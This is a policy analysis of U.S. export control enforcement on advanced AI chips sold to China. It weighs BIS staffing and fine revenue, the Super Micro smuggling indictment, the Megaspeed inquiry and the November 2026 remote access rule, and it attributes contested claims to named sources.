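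An approved license does not mean that chips were delivered. Kessler told Congress in July that H200 exports had been "minimal", and Nvidia said in November that it had stopped shipping them to China, so Lutnick was probably right in April that China had not yet bought any. But Coons and Shaheen were also worried about what his department was willing to approve for sale, and the license records support that worry.

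The critics also doubt that staffing is the bureau's main problem. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that Kessler had pressed his staff to speed up H200 approvals. Megaspeed, a Singapore computing company that has bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips since June 2024, is under investigation over possible diversion to China. In a letter on the Senate Banking Committee's website (2026), Elizabeth Warren and Coons cited reports that the investigation changed course after Nvidia's representatives contacted Commerce officials, a problem that more agents would not have done much to fix if the reports are right.

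The government disputes this account. In a joint statement, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said BIS opened the case in 2024, requested Nvidia's sales records in May 2025 and inspected Megaspeed in person that June. Justice then took the lead on the criminal side of the case. The two departments promised to pursue any criminal conduct fully.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says a January 2026 rule requires license applicants to meet significant extra security conditions before it will consider a sale case by case. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that "the proper chip restrictions are in place", days after the government restricted China's remote access to advanced chips in foreign data centers. BIS issued the remote access rule, but its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits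 the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing it.

Licensing H200 chips weakens the purpose of the controls, but it doesn't obviously reduce BIS's workload. The bureau still has to enforce the ban on Blackwell chips and check compliance with the conditions on H200 licenses. Wyden and Neal complained that Commerce had approved Chinese buyers with no physical presence at their listed addresses, a problem that more staff could catch. Van Hollen pressed Lutnick on the affiliates rule after claiming credit for an increase in BIS funding.

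### Nvidia's objection to the controls

Nvidia's argument under Huang was about the rules, not the BIS budget. If he was right, though, money for enforcing them is largely wasted.

Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang told CNN in June 2025 that "the goals of the export controls are not being achieved," according to *Nvidia is nixing China from its financial forecasts* (Rogelberg, 2025). He argued that cutting China off from American chips had pushed it to develop its own. Nvidia said it had missed $2.5 billion in revenue because the rules kept it from shipping H20s, and it took a $4.5 billion charge for excess stock. Huang wanted the government to state the goals of its controls clearly and test them over time, which seems reasonable whatever one thinks of his other arguments.

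Later events gave him some support. In *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, an analysis for the technology site Tom's Hardware, James (2026) wrote that domestic chips were taking over the Chinese market by August 2026. Beijing was approving H200 imports case by case and making companies keep most of their allowance outside the mainland.

But the same events also weaken his argument. After Washington relaxed its controls, Beijing limited purchases of Nvidia's chips to protect its domestic industry, as Lutnick had told the Senate. If the controls were what drove China toward its own chips, one might have expected Beijing to welcome Nvidia's back. China may by then have wanted independence from American suppliers whatever Washington did, though the earlier controls could have helped create that wish.

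Supporters of the controls reply that China still can't make enough good chips. ARI told appropriators in April 2026 that the controls had already hampered China's access to advanced AI hardware. Both sides can cite Huawei's chief executive, Ren Zhengfei, who said in June 2025 that Chinese chips were one generation behind Nvidia's but that his company was finding ways to improve their performance.

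Huang resigned on 12 November 2026, amid scrutiny of his relationship with a Megaspeed executive. PBS News' *What we know after Jensen Huang's resignation as Nvidia's CEO* (2026) reports that Colette Kress, the finance chief, took over as interim chief executive.

### The facts in dispute

Some of this disagreement is about values, such as how much chip research is worth against export enforcement. Much of it depends on questions of fact:

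- **What holds enforcement back.** Kessler says his officials have too many cases. His critics point to decisions by senior officials, which a larger staff would not change.
- **Whether new agents pay for themselves.** Lutnick's claim requires that extra agents bring in extra fines, year after year, and not just that BIS has recently collected some large ones.
- **What a BIS increase displaces.** In the FY2027 House bill it explains only a small part of the cuts elsewhere. That could change if the bureau keeps growing under a falling ceiling.
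- **What licensed chips do to smuggling.** Legal H200s might replace some smuggled chips, or they might simply add to China's supply. Few had arrived by mid-2026, so there is little evidence either way.
- **How fast China would have advanced without the controls.** Huang's case depends on the controls having sped up Chinese chipmaking by more than they held back Chinese AI.

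## Whether more money would stop more smuggling

Howard Lutnick's claim that enforcement agents pay for themselves is the easiest of the disputed claims to check, because BIS announces its large fines. It is much harder to tell whether the bureau could hire hundreds of new agents, or whether those agents would keep many chips out of China.

### Do agents pay for themselves?

Lutnick told Congress that agents "bring between 3 and 10 times their cost in fines annually", according to *More Guards, No Guides* (2026), a client note from the law firm Sheppard Mullin. The FY2027 request seeks $151.9 million for 290 new agents and 23 support staff, or about $485,000 per post. That covers more than salaries, including the cost of stationing more officers abroad. To match Lutnick's ratio, the new posts would have to bring in between $456 million and $1.5 billion in extra fines every year.

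Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July 2026 that BIS's penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. BIS's existing enforcement unit cost roughly $85 million a year at the time, so penalties came to about a fifth of its budget in 2024 and almost four times its budget in 2025. Penalties met Lutnick's ratio in 2025 but fell far short of it in 2024.

2024 was also an unusually low baseline. In April 2023, under President Biden, BIS fined the disk drive maker Seagate $300 million for sales to Huawei. The Departments of Commerce and Justice have called the recent rise an eighteen-fold increase "over the Biden administration", which is accurate only if 2024 is representative of all four years.

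Totals like these depend on whether a very large case closes that year. In the first six and a half months of FY2026, BIS imposed just over $258 million in civil penalties, of which $252 million came from one settlement with Applied Materials. Without it, the total would have been about $6 million, for a unit with a budget of $122 million that year.

Kessler named three landmark civil cases:

| Company | BIS penalties | What the case involved |
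|---|---|---|
| Applied Materials | $252 million | Chipmaking equipment |
| Cadence Design Systems | $95 million | Chip design software |
| Bosch | $36 million | Microelectronics and automotive software |

None of the three was about AI chips. The first two relate to China's ability to make its own, so they have some relevance to the AI controls, but smuggled Nvidia servers are a different problem.

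The AI chip cases have mostly been criminal. Under the Trump administration, prosecutors have charged 17 defendants in six semiconductor smuggling investigations, according to the two departments' joint statement. Such cases can end in prison sentences, which bring in no money, and a shell company in Southeast Asia may have little left to collect. An agent who spent two years breaking up a smuggling ring could therefore look like a loss on Lutnick's measure, while one who settled with a large American manufacturer would look very profitable. If Congress funds agents for the revenue, BIS will have a reason to prefer settlements with large manufacturers over smuggling cases.

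Kessler said that by July 2026 BIS had already doubled its 2025 "administrative penalties". If he meant the $324 million, the 2026 total would have to be about $648 million, but his three landmark settlements add up to only $383 million. The $324 million probably also includes criminal fines. If so, some of the credit belongs to federal prosecutors, whose salaries are not in the BIS budget.

BIS can't use the fines to hire anyone, because federal law generally requires agencies to deposit such money in the Treasury unless Congress provides otherwise. The government may also collect less than Kessler's figures, which are for penalties imposed, because BIS sometimes suspends part of a fine.

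So enforcement as a whole has probably covered its costs over the past few years, thanks to a handful of settlements. That is weaker than Lutnick's claim, and appropriators can't infer from it how much the next 290 agents would bring in. The big cases might have closed without them. To find out, appropriators would need a list of cases showing the money collected, the agent hours spent, and whether BIS found the violation or the company reported it.

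Fines could keep rising for other reasons. *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that pending legislation could push them higher. It also reports that government training and outreach for exporters has slowed. That might lead to more violations and therefore more fines, which would improve Lutnick's ratio even though export control had become less effective.

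### Can BIS fill the posts?

The request would expand the enforcement unit from 299 positions to 669. If BIS filled them all, more than half of the staff would be new, and the experienced agents would have to train them while working their own cases.

No public figures are known for filled enforcement posts, departures or average hiring time in 2025 or 2026. Kessler said his officials have more cases and leads than their counterparts at similar agencies, but gave no caseload figures.

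The clearest report of a staff shortage is WBHM's *Trump administration backs off Nvidia's 'H20' chip crackdown after Mar-a-Lago dinner*, which described an "exodus" of senior BIS staff in February 2025, including the government's most senior export control expert. A person familiar with the bureau said a lack of staff had helped delay new limits on the H20 chip. The shortage affected rule-writing, though, and may not have extended to investigators. It also predates the FY2026 increase.

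Since then BIS has shown that it can expand at least one part of the unit. In June 2025 Kessler said it had 12 export control officers abroad, and in July 2026 he said it had 25 enforcement officials overseas. If he was counting the same jobs, the bureau roughly doubled its presence abroad in 13 months. It now wants 65. Sheppard Mullin wrote in June 2026 that agents hired that fiscal year were "already working cases", but did not say how many had been hired.

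The unit has grown more slowly at home, gaining 52 budgeted positions between the FY2024 budget and July 2026. At that pace, adding the 370 in the request would take about 14 years. This gives a sense of how large the increase would be, but it isn't a fair forecast, because BIS was short of money for most of that time and might hire much faster with more.

Training adds a further delay. New federal criminal investigators usually start with a basic course of about twelve weeks, then have to learn export law and, for this work, something about chips and servers. Agents hired in the spring of 2027 would probably contribute little before FY2028. Even if appropriators fund the full request, the effects are unlikely to appear in the next year's case numbers.

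The CJS subcommittees could settle much of this question at little expense by using report language to require BIS to report each quarter how many posts are filled, how many people have left and how long new hires take to get from job offer to first case. If many of BIS's existing 299 positions turned out to be vacant, that would be a good argument for spreading the increase over several years.

### Would more agents stop more chips?

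In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is so wide because nobody counts smuggled chips directly, and they had to infer the number from public evidence, such as press reports about smuggling networks. If new agents cut smuggling in half, the change probably wouldn't show up in an estimate like this one.

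Criminal cases give a better idea of how the chips move. In March 2026, prosecutors charged a senior vice president of the server maker Super Micro and two associates with conspiring to smuggle servers with advanced Nvidia chips to China during 2024 and 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *3 Men Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle U.S. AI to China* (2026). Fox News put the value of the alleged scheme at $2.5 billion. Prosecutors say that it worked like this:

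1. Two of the defendants, working with brokers and customers in China, directed executives of a company in Southeast Asia to order servers from a US manufacturer, as if for the company's own use.
2. The manufacturer delivered the servers, many of them assembled in the United States, to that company.
3. The company repacked them in unmarked boxes and shipped them to China.
4. The conspirators used false documents to hide what they were doing and set up dummy servers to mislead inspectors.

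The last detail comes from MCAC's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a repost of the Justice Department's announcement. Police arrested two of the men on the day prosecutors unsealed the indictment, and the third was a fugitive. Prosecutors still have to prove the allegations in court.

It isn't clear which agency first learned of the scheme, or how. *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, names the US attorney and two senior FBI officials, one from counterintelligence and one from the New York field office. Kessler says only that BIS agents "helped obtain" the indictment. If BIS found the scheme through its own leads, the case supports hiring more BIS analysts. If a tip or an FBI source exposed it, the same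 money might do more if it went to whistleblower rewards, which Senator Rounds proposed in 2025, or to the FBI, whose budget the same CJS subcommittees write.

The case suggests that more staff could help, but that they would need time for thorough inspections. Assuming about $50,000 for each chip and its share of the server, $2.5 billion would buy around 50,000 chips, more than a third of Grunewald and Fist's median estimate for a whole year. If most of those servers reached China, catching the network a year earlier would have kept a lot of computing power out of the country. But inspections apparently took place, and the smugglers planned for them. Sending 40 more officers abroad will help less if dummy machines can fool them. The officers would need time to check serial numbers, come back unannounced and compare the machines with sales records.

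Companies can also stop a sale before BIS gets involved. Within two weeks, prosecutors announced a second case, against three people accused of trying to send servers to China through a company in Thailand. Nvidia told CRN that the would-be smugglers had failed its checks and "did not receive GPUs from us" (*US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*). Nvidia has an interest in saying so, but if it is right, screening by sellers is a cheap complement to enforcement.

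More agents would very likely produce more cases. This could plausibly also reduce smuggling, by breaking up networks and making the business riskier, but the number of cases can't show whether it does. Seventeen defendants could be most of the people in the trade or a small fraction of them. Better evidence would come from visiting a random sample of buyers every year and recording what share of their chips had gone missing. BIS could start now in a few countries, before most of the new officers arrive, to establish a baseline. Black-market prices in China would also help. If enforcement is working, smuggled chips should become more expensive relative to the same chips elsewhere, although legal H200 sales would complicate the comparison.

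### The Megaspeed inquiry

The Megaspeed case helps test whether staffing is the main constraint, because BIS found the company early. According to the joint statement, the Commerce Department opened its 2024 investigation after detecting suspicious activity through its own monitoring. Singaporean police joined BIS agents for the June 2025 inspection, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the same month. The Justice Department then took the lead.

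Press reports based largely on unnamed officials give a more complicated account. The New York Times reported that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, emailed the agents to ask about the inquiry and said that Kessler had given Nvidia permission to contact them. Some officials thought Kessler's contact with Nvidia had broken procedure and might taint the case, and they said the case moved to the Justice Department to protect it, according to the extract in Slashdot's *Commerce Dept. Chip Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention* (2026). Giving Kessler's side, a Commerce official said that the agents declined to meet Nvidia and forwarded the emails to Kessler, who told them to keep handling the case strictly by the book, according to Stanciuc's *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (2026).

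YAC News' *U.S. officials restricted Nvidia chip-smuggling inquiry after lawyer's call* (2026) also reports that investigators had been told to clear all contact with Nvidia through Kessler. It is not known who gave that instruction or whether it slowed the case. Nvidia says Teter was providing information and trying to help stop illegal shipments.

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Public Trust Tracker's timeline, *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026), listed no public charges when it was updated on 1 December, almost a year and a half after the inspection. Nobody has yet shown publicly that Megaspeed's chips reached China.

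At least four months passed between the opening of the case and the request for Nvidia's sales records in May 2025. Agents may have been overworked, and a larger budget might have shortened that delay by paying for more of them. More agents would have made less difference after that. According to press reports, the investigators stopped because of how senior officials had behaved and because the Justice Department asked them to. The official account is that prosecutors have had the case for most of the time it has been open, and the BIS budget doesn't pay for prosecutors.

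Some of the remaining steps needed a decision more than staff. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Has Not Added Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist* (2026) reported that Commerce had still not blacklisted Megaspeed by 10 November 2026. According to Public Trust Tracker, Singapore's government asked for American help in September 2025 and says it got "limited information or assistance". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has accused Commerce of ignoring reports that Megaspeed was moving Nvidia technology to China, and Lutnick has agreed to testify to the Senate about the case (The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026)). Senators could most usefully ask him for a dated record of who was working on the case and when they had to stop.

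Jensen Huang's resignation made the inquiry front-page news, partly because the former Megaspeed executive in the scandal is a suspected Chinese spy, according to CBS News' *Timeline of a scandal*. None of this is evidence that the company smuggled chips, but it increased the pressure for tougher rules, and BIS issued one within days.

### More to enforce: the remote access rule

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could rent time on advanced American chips in a foreign data center instead of smuggling them. BIS concluded in 2009 that providing computing power over the cloud was not an export and confirmed that view in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a note by the law firm Wiley.

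The rule that BIS filed on 16 November narrows this gap. It took effect three days later. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains the main changes:

- Exporters need a license if they know that chips will go to a data center providing "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.
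- "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 of them. Linked data centers count together.
- The rule also covers later changes in use. A data center that bought its chips for permitted customers may need a license before it rents them to Chinese ones.
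- Advanced chips now need a license to go to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, with an exception for certain buyers that have US headquarters.

Commerce chose those five countries because it sees a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion there, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026).

The last change could make smuggling cases easier to bring. In a scheme like the one prosecutors describe in the server case, servers sold to a front company in Malaysia or Singapore would now generally need a license before leaving the United States, so officials could examine the buyer first. If the seller didn't get a license, agents could bring a case over that violation without tracing every box to China.

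Remote access will be harder to police. An officer who visits a data center can count the servers, but needs contracts, payment records and research into who owns the customer to find out who is renting them. A Chinese company could also split its orders among several subsidiaries or data centers to stay below the threshold. Investigators would also have to prove what the exporter knew. The rule requires data centers, foreign chip factories and exporters to investigate their own customers. This shifts some of the work to industry, but BIS will still have to check that they do it properly.

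Licensing officers will be affected first. Data centers that were already providing significant computing power to the affected companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a license. BIS may still be operating on stopgap funding then. The administration drew up its budget request about seven months before the rule came out and included only 38 new posts for engineers and technical experts in the licensing unit. Sheppard Mullin found no mention of the existing license backlog in the request.
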